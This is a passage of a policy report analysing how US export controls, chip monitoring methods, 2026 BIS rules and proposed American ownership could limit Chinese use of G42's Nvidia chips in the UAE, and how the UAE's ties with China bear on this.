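A chip can be in the right building and still be training a model for a Chinese military laboratory. To detect this, an inspector would start with the operator's records. Cloud companies already log how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with how much power, for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats these records as the most immediately available form of monitoring.

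Avellar and Grunewald convert them into a total amount of computing by multiplying a chip's top speed by the share of that speed used, the number of seconds and the number of chips. For example, if a customer rents 1,000 chips, each capable of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second (about the speed of Nvidia's GB300), and uses 40% of that speed for 30 days, the total is about 2.6 × 10^24 operations.

This customer would take over three years to reach 10^26 operations, the amount of training computation above which the Biden administration once required developers to report a model. The US approved up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025, according to the Middle East Institute. Together, those chips could reach the threshold in about 33 days. G42 should notice a single customer training a very large model, because the job would take up most of those chips. A smaller job is easier to miss, particularly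 if the customer splits it between several accounts or cloud companies.

All of this assumes that G42 keeps its logs honestly. It could delete a customer from them or mislabel a job. Two recent proposals would let an outsider check the logs against something G42 doesn't control.

One way to monitor the chips is to measure their electricity use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training a model, running a finished model and doing other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it hadn't seen before. This could help enforce rules that bar Chinese customers from training models but allow other uses. The chip's own readings are less trustworthy than the probe's, because someone can fake or replay them. But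 an inspector would need to get a probe into G42's building, and the method would be much harder to apply to thousands of chips than to one.

The other approach is to monitor the traffic between a cluster and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records this traffic in a way both the operator and the inspector can trust. The inspector could later test whether the declared jobs account for the recorded traffic. The paper offers only a schematic design, so G42 couldn't just buy and install the device.

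### Finding out who the customer is

None of these measurements reveals who is behind an account, so G42 has to check its customers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that sellers collect the names of a customer's owners, directors and parent companies, ask what it wants the chips for, and screen the names against US government lists. Software can search company records for hidden links, but it will miss a Chinese owner whose name isn't in those records. Well-organised buyers can also set up a front company with a plausible business.

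A customer can also change its behaviour after passing the check. Suppose an Emirati engineering firm rents 200 chips and gives its password to a Chinese company. The chips are in Abu Dhabi, the account belongs to an approved customer and the computing load looks normal. G42 might notice logins at odd hours or payments from a third party, but the Chinese company could route its connection through the engineering firm's office. To detect the sharing, G42 would probably need to question the firm about its work, and an outsider checking on G42 would need to know that it had done so.

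The COP could correctly show a Chinese customer using G42's chips without revealing a breach of US rules, because that use could be legal if no licence condition or contract forbids it. As of July 2026, American export regulations didn't directly cover access to chips through the cloud, according to Avellar and Grunewald. BIS can restrict such access through licence conditions, and another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it wider powers.

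### Who sees the data and who can inspect

The public descriptions don't identify who would receive the information. Helberg said "American policymakers", while the embassy refers to "US partners", which could mean BIS, Nvidia or Microsoft. G42 mentions "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which might be a live feed or a quarterly meeting. Raw signed replies from every chip would be far more useful to BIS than a dashboard prepared by G42, because BIS staff could test the signatures themselves rather than rely on G42's conclusions.

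G42's export licences came with reporting duties, but Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports that the July 2026 rule lets it import advanced chips without individual licences. A voluntary COP could therefore become more important, but G42 could stop providing it and hasn't explained what would happen if it did.

No published terms give American inspectors the right to enter G42's data centres without notice. The licence conditions that CSIS saw included inspections, but nobody has said how much warning G42 would get, and Microsoft's audit rights cover only its own technology. An operator with enough warning could stage what inspectors see. In 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to fool inspectors,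 and one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper test. BIS would pick chips at random by serial number, and the owner would have to send them to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If 1% of G42's 35,000 chips had gone missing and BIS asked for 150, it would have about a 78% chance of picking at least one missing chip. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time, but embassy staff would need to recognise a fake.

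### After an alarm

Most alarms would probably come from failed chips rather than stolen ones. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% a year needed replacing. At that rate, G42 would replace around 160 of its 35,000 chips a year, or three a week. A failed chip would stop responding, just as a stolen one would, so BIS would need proof of what happened to every failed chip, such as a record of its return to Nvidia.

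Somebody also has to act on alarms that have no innocent explanation. Location checks like Nvidia's only produce a report. *5G CATS* proposes hardware that could also act against a chip outside its authorised area. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a tamper-proof enclosure that could destroy the chip if somebody interfered with it, but estimates that it would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit.

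With the current hardware, people would have to respond to an alarm. G42 could suspend the customer, and BIS could investigate, impose penalties or stop further exports. The public documents on the COP don't set a deadline for G42 to report an alarm or specify whether an American official could order it to cut a customer off. If G42 reviews its own alarms first, it could dismiss one that BIS would have wanted to pursue.

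### Hardware outside the system

The COP would cover only American chips, so it can't show whether G42 has gone back to Chinese suppliers. A Huawei AI processor has no Nvidia key, and no landmark server would check for it. G42 could report accurately on every American chip while running Chinese ones in another building. The gateway proposal has the same limit, because it leaves undeclared computers for others to address.

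Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency later began to use a much broader range of information about each country. For G42, infrared images, which can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, could supplement electricity bills and delivery records. The images wouldn't show whether the chips inside were Chinese or American, so an inspector would still have to check in person.

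## The 2026 export rule and the demand that G42 become American

A July 2026 rule lets G42 buy advanced American chips without an individual licence until 6 April 2027. The rule probably also ended the security conditions on G42's earlier licence. In November BIS restored one important limit, on supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, but that doesn't replace the inspections and breach reports that came with a licence. To keep its access after April, G42 has to become a "U.S. company", a term that BIS hasn't defined, or persuade the Commerce Department to approve it again.

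### From a framework to a licence

The US and UAE governments agreed a framework for cooperation on AI in May 2025. It allowed for exports of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, according to TNW, with about a fifth of them for G42. Every shipment still needed a licence. The first licences under the framework, in October 2025, reportedly included nothing for G42.

A month later the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s for the company, about a third of what the company had hoped to get each year. That many chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an article on Just Security, an American website about national security law. The department reportedly acted only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. It also attached security and reporting conditions, which are unpublished. By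 July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

This process frustrated the Emiratis, but it gave BIS a regular chance to review G42's conduct before more chips left the United States. The July rule removed that chance. TNW, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House after the war with Iran began. Just Security suggests that officials wanted to revive stalled investments and reward an ally in the war, and that the Trump family's business with the sheikh may have helped.

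### What the July rule allows

BIS set out the new terms in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a Federal Register rule that took effect on 10 July. It removed the UAE from two groups of countries that face tighter controls, one because of concerns about missiles and the other because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the UAE had been subject to the licence requirement for some advanced chips because it was in the missile group. The UAE is now in Country Group A:5, made up mostly of close American allies. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, summarising a Wall Street Journal story in *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), compared the UAE's new treatment to that of European countries, South Korea and Japan.

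That comparison is too generous for AI chips. When BIS issued the rule, it wasn't enforcing a licence requirement for advanced chips going to other countries in the group, unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE, except when the final recipient and every end user are on a new list of approved entities.

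| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | Standing permission for other sensitive goods | Expiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review its applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
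| Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

The approvals for American companies automatically cover their subsidiaries, but G42's entry names only the parent company and G42 Cloud Technology. Core42 has a separate entry. Khazna, Presight and M42 aren't listed, so they would apparently need their own approval or a licence to receive controlled chips as end users. Conventus Law (2026) advises sellers to check that every recipient is approved for the particular goods and to keep screening customers and uses.

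The list doesn't show where the chips will go, so it doesn't help outsiders identify all of G42's sites. BIS left the address column blank for both G42 and Core42, and a note in the rule refers to deliveries to any of an approved organisation's addresses in the UAE. The rule also sets no limit on the number of chips, although BIS describes it as consistent with the May 2025 framework.

BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's support against Iran, its investment in the United States and its own system of export controls. It didn't mention G42's break with Huawei or the sale of its Chinese investments, and the rule doesn't make G42's approval depend on either of them lasting. G42 could buy Huawei servers without automatically losing its place on the list, though BIS might count the purchase against the company later.

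BIS changed the UAE's missile status less than a year after the Financial Times reported that G42 technology had improved Chinese missiles, but the restrictions it lifted concerned missile and drone work in the UAE itself. Some missile-related goods still need authorisation, and the rule doesn't permit anyone to send them on to China.

### What happens on 6 April 2027

In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their approved status. The binding text, a short note under the list, doesn't mention nationality. It ends their authorisation automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

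Read strictly, the note lets BIS extend the approval without any change of ownership. It also means that G42 could become American and still lose its permission if BIS did nothing. BIS would probably act if the companies had done what it asked, but the introduction doesn't guarantee that it will.

G42 can instead submit an application, which the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell G42 the decision. G42 would need to apply by about 2 March to be sure of an answer before its approval expires. The Defense Department normally reviews export licence applications, but the rule gives it no role in this decision.

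BIS has promised to assess applications case by case and consider the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". That would be a good time to ask for equipment registers, disposal records and the list of investors in the old Chinese fund. But the rule doesn't require an audit or inspection before approval, and 30 days is very little time to examine a company with data centres at some 30 sites. Officials would have to start before G42 applied or rely largely on documents the company gave them.

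### Did the old conditions disappear?

Just Security argues that the July rule let G42 buy chips without the security conditions placed on earlier shipments, and also removed limits on Chinese remote access, because those limits existed only in export licences.

The first claim is right about new purchases. Licence conditions can't apply to a chip that needs no licence, and the July rule doesn't replace them with a general set of security conditions. It is less clear what applies to chips that arrived before July. The export regulations normally release companies from the conditions on past shipments once the same goods no longer need a licence, so G42 may have been freed from those obligations too. BIS could have reached a separate agreement with G42, but neither has published one. It is also unclear whether the old conditions would apply again if G42's approval expired in April.

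The legal background supports Just Security on remote access. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Since November 2023, a Chinese company has needed a licence to own advanced chips in Abu Dhabi, wherever the company is located, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. But it could rent the same chips from a local operator unless that operator's licence forbade it.

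The approved-entity list probably doesn't close this gap. All end users have to be on it, but BIS presumably used "end user" to mean an organisation that possesses and operates the chips. If cloud customers counted too, G42 could serve only the organisations on the list, which would rule out nearly every private customer it has.

Just Security was right that the general limits on Chinese cloud customers had gone, but other limits survived. BIS stated in July that approval doesn't override part 744 of its regulations, which restricts exports for particular uses and to particular users. That part includes the Entity List, so G42 still couldn't transfer American chips to Huawei. It also covers certain weapons and military-intelligence uses.

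The same article also goes too far in claiming that G42 could now build huge data centres "at home and abroad". The list covers chips sent to or within the UAE. To put chips in Kenya or France, G42 would have to follow the rules for those countries.

### How much the November rule restores

The gap on remote access lasted about four months. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning it took effect immediately while the government collected comments. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the accompanying press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

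A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if those companies' ultimate parents are headquartered there. Export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't avoid the requirement simply by not asking.

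G42's place on the approved-entity list shouldn't exempt it from the new control. BIS put the control in part 744, and it had said in July that approval doesn't override that part.

The control also covers chips that G42 already has. If a data centre starts supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies after its chips arrive, the owner or operator has to get a licence. This applies even if the owner or operator had nothing to do with the original export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That deadline falls seven weeks before G42's approval expires. A licence application from G42 would be useful evidence about its customers, but BIS doesn't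 normally publish applications.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's specifications imply a score of about 15,800 for an H100 and 60,000 for a GB300. The threshold is therefore equivalent to:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800, or about 760 H100s
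- 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000, or about 200 GB300s

G42 could therefore supply Chinese companies with about 200 of its 35,000 approved GB300s, or 0.6%, without exceeding the limit. If each chip performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and the customer uses 40% of that speed, 200 chips would take nearly 16 years to reach 10^26 operations. That is far too slow to train a very large model, but 200 chips are plenty for running finished models or training small ones.

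The threshold applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. A Chinese company that rented 200 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres could in principle reach 10^26 operations in about 19 months. Training one model that way would be hard, and connecting the sites to do it might make them "linked". The definition matters for G42 because Khazna plans to manage all its sites from one command centre. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as ones networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Shared cooling controls probably wouldn't meet that description, but a shared cloud platform might.

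In some ways the new rule is stricter than the reported Microsoft contract. The contract bars Chinese firms from training models, while the rule also covers running them. The rule is based on a firm's ultimate parent company, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by registering a subsidiary in Dubai. BIS also expects data centre operators to investigate direct and indirect ownership.

A company that a Chinese businessman personally owns and runs from Dubai might fall outside the licence requirement, since it has neither a Chinese headquarters nor a Chinese parent company. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online shop. ByteDance could presumably rent chips in Abu Dhabi to rank videos, and someone would have to check that it wasn't using them to train a chatbot. BIS will review licence applications case by case,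 so even large Chinese customers aren't banned outright.

Compared with the conditions on individual licences, the November rule restores only part of what the July rule removed. Microsoft's 2024 licence, for example, barred staff of any organisation headquartered in China, even if they used only a small amount of computing. The conditions that CSIS saw in G42's documents also covered inspections, security monitoring and breach reports. Customer checks don't replace any of these, and they don't cover a hacker who steals a model from an Emirati data centre.

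G42 and the Emirati government have strong reasons to take the rule seriously. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status. It added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but not for the UAE. Nvidia has also warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule that could expose them to*).

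Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's November statements about the legal status of earlier deployments serving Chinese customers "significant but contestable". BIS may therefore argue that some remote access was already illegal before the rule, despite its earlier opinions on cloud computing, but a company accused of a breach in that period would have a reasonable defence.

### What Congress could add

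BIS can weaken the November rule as easily as it made it. Comments close on 19 January 2027, and the final version may have a higher threshold or more exemptions. BIS could also leave the text alone and stop enforcing it, as it did with the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that rule, then took 18 months to repeal it formally.

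Legislation would be harder to abandon. In early December 2026 Congress was considering adding stricter chip controls to its annual defence bill, which it passes nearly every year and which often includes unrelated measures. One possible model is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a post by the data-centre services company Introl.

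That act would give BIS express power over remote access. The November rule regulates access indirectly, by requiring a licence for the chips that make it possible. Operators could challenge this by citing BIS's earlier opinions that cloud computing fell outside its regulations. With express power, BIS would be less open to that challenge and could more easily regulate a customer's use of chips below the present threshold.

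But BIS wouldn't be obliged to use the power it was given. A future administration that wanted to please Abu Dhabi could grant licences freely or set a very high threshold. If Congress wanted the limits on G42 to last, it would have to write them into the law, or at least require BIS to report which Emirati data centres serve Chinese companies and on what terms. The Chip Security Act's location checks would help establish where G42's chips are but wouldn't identify the Chinese customers.

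### The search for American owners

Just Security cites a reported promise by Emirati officials to turn G42 into an American company with mainly American shareholders. If that account is accurate, the promise is more specific than the July rule, which doesn't mention a majority.

By mid-July G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, Al Bayan reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. In September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The options included bringing in an American majority shareholder or establishing a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision, and its representative told Bloomberg that it doesn't comment on confidential discussions, as TNW noted. Also in September, Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that G42 was in exploratory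 talks to raise billions of dollars from potential investors.

G42 could raise money from Americans without selling them control, and the price of control depends on who sells the shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that G42 is worth $50 billion and Americans already own 20%, or $10 billion. If Sheikh Tahnoon's companies sold them existing shares, the Americans would need to buy another $15 billion to reach half. If G42 issued new shares, they would need to buy $30 billion, because the money raised would add to the company's value. They would then own $40 billion of a company worth $80 billion. At that valuation, raising a few billion dollars would bring in American partners but leave them far short of a majority.

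American ownership would probably make G42's position more secure politically, since Washington is less likely to cut off a company with powerful American shareholders, but it wouldn't give G42 a right to chips. American companies also need permission to put advanced chips in the UAE, and the ones that don't need individual licences are exempt only because BIS put them on its list, and BIS can take them off it. So TNW seems wrong to argue that American ownership appeals to G42 because it would turn a temporary licence into something like a property right.

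### What "U.S. company" could mean

BIS used the term "U.S.-headquartered" for Microsoft and the other American firms on its list but "U.S. companies" for what G42 and Core42 should become. It didn't define the second term or explain the difference in wording. G42 could pass some of the several plausible tests for being a U.S. company with little real change.

Registration is the easiest, because lawyers could form a company in Delaware and put it at the top of the group within days. If Sheikh Tahnoon's Royal Group owned all the shares in the new parent, G42 would be American on paper but have the same beneficial owner. Delaware doesn't publish the shareholders of private companies, so outsiders would learn no more about ownership than they can from Abu Dhabi's registers.

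The headquarters test would be stronger if BIS looked at where executives make decisions. G42 would then need more than a nominal office, but it could relocate Xiao and a few colleagues while leaving most of the engineers in Abu Dhabi.

Requiring Americans to own a majority of shares sounds more demanding and is closest to the reported Emirati promise, but it would not guarantee American control. Shares can carry different voting rights, so Royal Group could sell 51% of the economic interest and keep enough votes to choose the board. Even with equal votes, one Emirati shareholder with 49% would usually outvote dozens of American funds that each held 1% or 2% and rarely acted together.

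The most useful test would be who controls G42, meaning who can appoint its directors, dismiss its chief executive and veto a contract. BIS could also ask whether the American shareholders borrowed their money from Emirati state funds or have agreed to sell their shares back later. Without those questions, G42's real owners could be as hard to identify as the investors behind its old Chinese fund.

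BIS could settle much of this by publishing a definition. The law on TikTok's ownership is a precedent because it set a public test of foreign control.

### What would change and what would stay the same

American courts could order a parent company registered in the United States to produce records and its executives to testify. Prosecutors could charge the company under many American laws for crimes committed abroad, and US sanctions would apply to it directly. If it listed on an American stock exchange, it would also have to publish accounts and name its large shareholders, which would give outsiders more information than anything G42 has disclosed so far.

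This improves on the present arrangement, in which the US government's hold over G42 is mainly through the chips. It would particularly help in a dispute over records, because an American court could order the parent to hand over documents that its Emirati subsidiary held, provided the parent had control over them.

Some of these powers could drive away G42's most important customers. An American G42 would fall under the Cloud Act, which already worries Core42's Emirati clients. G42 could tell Emirati ministries that their data was encrypted, so the company could not read it even if a court ordered it handed over. But the encryption would also hide the ministries' work from G42's American owners.

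American ownership alone also wouldn't prevent a transfer like the one alleged in the missile accusation, because software that an Emirati subsidiary wrote itself could remain outside export controls even if the parent were American. US citizens and companies face separate limits on helping certain foreign military programmes, but the subsidiary's other employees might not face them. To prevent such a transfer, the new owners would need their own rules on sharing software and someone to enforce them.

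The data centres would remain in Abu Dhabi, where police could enter them, courts could issue orders to their staff, and the government could pass a law that conflicted with American instructions. The government could also demand a veto over important decisions before it let foreigners take a majority stake in a company that handles so much state data. Sheikh Tahnoon would still be the national security adviser even if he stepped down as G42's chairman.

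Iranian missiles would also threaten G42's data centers regardless of who owned the company. Just Security reports that Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain had been offline since early March, and that Iran had threatened the Stargate UAE campus, where OpenAI plans to use capacity that G42 is building. American owners would give Washington another reason to defend the site.

Becoming American could reduce scrutiny of some G42 businesses. Approval for a US-headquartered AI company extends to its subsidiaries. If BIS listed G42 as a US-headquartered company, Khazna and Presight would gain access to chips without being named, and the group could also receive the wider range of sensitive goods that Microsoft can now receive. In the five countries where BIS introduced new licence requirements in November, qualifying American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. G42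 could therefore gain more freedom to expand abroad before anyone had established whether its behaviour had changed.

The new owners would also have mixed motives. They would face penalties for breaking US law, but they would have paid for a fast-growing business whose biggest clients are arms of the Emirati state. Microsoft is already in this position, and an investment fund with no technical staff would be worse than Microsoft at inspecting G42.

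### Leverage after the chips arrive

Once a chip is in Abu Dhabi, the US government can't easily get it back, because it would need Emirati cooperation to collect it. It can still refuse permission to move or resell the chip, fine companies that break the rules and press Nvidia to stop servicing the chip.

BIS has also been reluctant to order operators to switch off equipment. When it clarified in May 2026 that Chinese-owned companies abroad needed licences for advanced chips, it let legitimate data centres keep using and servicing chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). That exemption concerned the May guidance and wouldn't protect G42 from every later rule, but it suggests that BIS treats running data centres differently from new purchases of chips.

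The stronger threat is to withhold the next generation of chips. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. Suppose G42 has chips equal to 1% of one quarter's worldwide sales, and BIS then refuses to let it buy any more. If sales keep growing at that rate, its fixed stock will be equivalent to:

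- 0.5% of quarterly sales after 9 months
- 0.25% after 18 months, because 1% ÷ 2^(18/9) = 0.25%
- about 0.06% after three years

G42 would lose three-quarters of its relative position in 18 months, even if it kept all its chips. This would be very damaging for a company that wants to train leading models or rent computers to those who do, and it would make G42 a poor long-term partner for OpenAI and Microsoft.

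The chips would keep working. At the American supercomputing centre's failure rate of 0.45% a year, G42 would lose fewer than 240 of 35,000 in those 18 months. The rest could train the same models as before, and probably better ones as software improved. If G42 had decided to let a Chinese laboratory use them, cutting off new supplies would punish the company without stopping the laboratory.

G42 might try to weaken the threat by buying as many chips as possible before April 2027, but power and buildings limit how many it can install. If 35,000 GB300s fill 100 megawatts, the first 200 megawatts of the Stargate cluster would take about 70,000 chips, and the full 5-gigawatt campus planned around it would take about 1.75 million. Before the war, a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took around 22 months to connect, according to a calculation published in Just Security. G42's licence-free period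 lasts only nine months, so it can fill buildings that are nearly ready but will need permission for most of the campus after that. This gives BIS considerable leverage when the approval comes up for renewal.

The United States has more leverage over G42 than over the UAE, whose officials would have other ways to get more computing power even if G42's business suffered. Emirati government agencies can still receive advanced chips without a licence after April, and so can Microsoft, Oracle and the other listed American companies. BIS excluded government contractors from the agencies' approval, so G42 couldn't simply take delivery on a ministry's behalf. But it isn't clear whether a ministry could buy the chips and hire G42 to run them.

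Washington would also have to be willing to carry out the threat. Doing so would cost Nvidia sales, disrupt a project that OpenAI depends on and anger a government that has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. In July the administration gave the UAE most of what it wanted and, as far as Just Security could tell, got no new security commitments in return. Emirati officials could reasonably doubt that the administration would cut G42 off over anything less than a proven transfer to China.

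BIS would find a shorter approval easier to use than a complete refusal. The July rule lets BIS decide the scope of each new authorisation, so it could renew G42's access for six or nine months at a time and ask for inspections, customer records or an audit before each renewal. The Emiratis would probably resent this, because investors dislike building when permission may soon run out. But short approvals would restore the regular examination that BIS gave up in July, and they wouldn't depend on finding an American buyer.

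## The UAE's continuing ties with China

The UAE's trade with China is growing quickly, the two countries' air forces train together, and Chinese companies supply Emirati phone networks and cloud computing. G42's pledges never covered these ties, and the UAE can keep them while G42 avoids Chinese technology. But the government that maintains them also controls G42, so it could fairly easily arrange a return to Chinese suppliers. The main obstacle at the moment is that China can't offer G42 enough good AI chips.

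### Trade and investment

China is the UAE's largest trading partner, and non-oil trade between them grew by nearly a quarter in a year to more than $118 billion in 2025, the UAE's industry minister, Sultan Al Jaber, wrote in China Daily's *A partnership through thick and thin* (2026). The UAE's total non-oil trade that year was $1.03 trillion, according to TradeArabia's *UAE's total non-oil foreign trade hits $1.03 trillion in 2025, says report* (2026). If both figures use the same definition, China's share was about 11%. Dubai's non-oil trade with China grew by about 23%, and Chinese direct investment in the emirate roughly tripled, according to Xinhua's *23 بالمائة نموا للتجارة غير النفطية بين الصين ودبي في عام 2025* (2026).

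Al Jaber was writing for a Chinese state newspaper and had good reason to flatter, but the deals he listed are specific. He also runs Abu Dhabi's national oil company, ADNOC. China is its largest customer, and ADNOC has agreed to sell it another 134,000 barrels of crude a day. Chinese companies will supply the batteries for a solar project in Abu Dhabi that is meant to deliver a gigawatt of power around the clock. In April 2026 Abu Dhabi's crown prince took a delegation to Beijing, where the two sides signed two dozen agreements, some on technology.

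Sovereign-fund investment is harder to measure because the Emirati funds don't publish a combined figure for China. But at least one state investor was still investing there after G42 said it was getting out. In December 2023, less than two weeks after Xiao's first pledge, CYVN, an investment company that the Abu Dhabi government controls, agreed to invest $2.2 billion in the Chinese electric-car maker NIO. That is more than 20 times the value of 42XFund's ByteDance stake.

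Very little of this gives China access to American chips. It is far larger than G42's Chinese stakes were, though, which shows why Abu Dhabi was willing to give up G42's Chinese business but is unlikely to cut its wider ties with China.

### Phone networks and Chinese clouds

Both Emirati phone companies, e& and du, chose Huawei as a supplier when they began building 5G networks in 2019. e& signed a memorandum with Huawei on greener infrastructure in 2024, after G42 had promised to move away from Huawei. du also buys from European suppliers. Tanner reports in *Du and Nokia deploy six-carrier aggregation tech on 5G-A network* that du recently worked with Nokia on a faster version of its 5G network. But neither operator seems to have published how much of its network equipment comes from Huawei, so the Nokia announcement doesn't show that Huawei's share is falling.

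Chinese companies also sell computing power in the UAE. Alibaba has run a cloud data centre in Dubai since 2016 and opened another in 2025. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centres and supplied phone networks across the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain. It groups the four countries together, so it doesn't establish what each company has in the UAE. The article calls the Gulf's turn towards American suppliers fragile because the Chinese infrastructure is still running.

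These clouds could make G42's promises easier to keep, because a Chinese firm in Dubai can rent ordinary servers from Alibaba instead of G42. But Alibaba would need a US licence to own the most advanced American chips in Dubai, so a Chinese customer that wants them has a reason to approach G42 or a middleman.

### Joint exercises and the suspected Chinese bases

In August 2026 China's defence ministry announced Falcon Shield 2026, the fourth joint exercise between the Chinese and Emirati air forces, according to Xinhua's *China, UAE to hold joint air force training* (2026). The ministry scheduled the exercise for late August to mid-September at Hotan in Xinjiang, with aircraft from both countries in mixed formations. Al-Monitor's *UAE-China air drills deepen with fourth Falcon Shield exercise* (2026) describes a military relationship that has moved beyond arms sales into increasingly regular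 operational training.

A blog post, The Levant Files' *The Chinese Are Coming* (2026), reports that the UAE hosted the exercise for the first time in December 2025, and that China sent J-10 fighters, radar planes and refuelling tankers. If that is right, Chinese military aircraft were training in the UAE a month after Washington approved G42's chips and a month before the UAE joined an American technology alliance. In that case, the US government evidently didn't make technology cooperation depend on the UAE ending military training with China.

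The same post says the UAE took French-built Mirage fighters and an Airbus tanker to the early exercises in Xinjiang. The Emirati air force also flies American F-16s, and leaving those at home would be a sensible way to train with China without showing it American equipment. This is a small example of the separation the UAE says it can maintain in AI.

The intelligence claims are more worrying. *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE*, published by Middle East Eye, cites two former senior US officials who said American agencies had concluded around 2020 that Chinese soldiers were at Zayed Military City, an Emirati base in Abu Dhabi. The US had asked to enter part of the base, and the UAE had refused. The officials wouldn't explain how the agencies reached their conclusion or what the soldiers were doing, and it isn't clear whether any are still there. The Emirati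 and Chinese embassies in Washington didn't reply to the outlet. The refusal proves little on its own, since most countries keep some areas closed to allies, so the claim depends on unpublished intelligence.

The port near Abu Dhabi is a more useful case because the UAE responded to American pressure there. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that China was building a military facility at the port, and then that the UAE had halted the work at Washington's request. Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the UAE's president, confirmed in December 2021 that the work had stopped but denied that the facilities were military. Work had started again a year later, according to leaked American documents reported by the Washington Post and summarised by Middle East Eye.

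If the leak was accurate, the UAE stopped a Chinese project when Washington complained and resumed it within about a year. That is the closest precedent for G42 quietly going back on its promises, but it is imperfect. The documents recorded what American agencies believed, and the UAE disputed the purpose of the site from the start. G42 also has more to lose than a port operator because its business depends on American chips.

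The UAE doesn't always accept American terms to get American technology. After it established relations with Israel in 2020, the US promised it F-35 fighter jets, but the sale stalled under the Biden administration, partly over Emirati ties with China. The UAE kept those ties and ordered 80 French Rafale fighters in December 2021. The Rafale was an acceptable alternative to the F-35, but the UAE doesn't yet have an acceptable alternative to Nvidia's chips.

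### Chinese AI models as a separate test

An inspector could find no Chinese servers or shareholders at G42 and still find a Chinese AI model running on its Nvidia chips. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their models. Anyone can download, change and run these open-weight models without signing a contract with the developer.

The best-documented Emirati case is K2 Think, a model for mathematical and scientific reasoning. G42 launched it in September 2025 together with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), the Abu Dhabi university that came up in Gallagher's letter. Its Chinese origins are no secret. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *K2-Think*, explain that they started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and list what they added:

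| Part of K2 Think | What the team used | Where it came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
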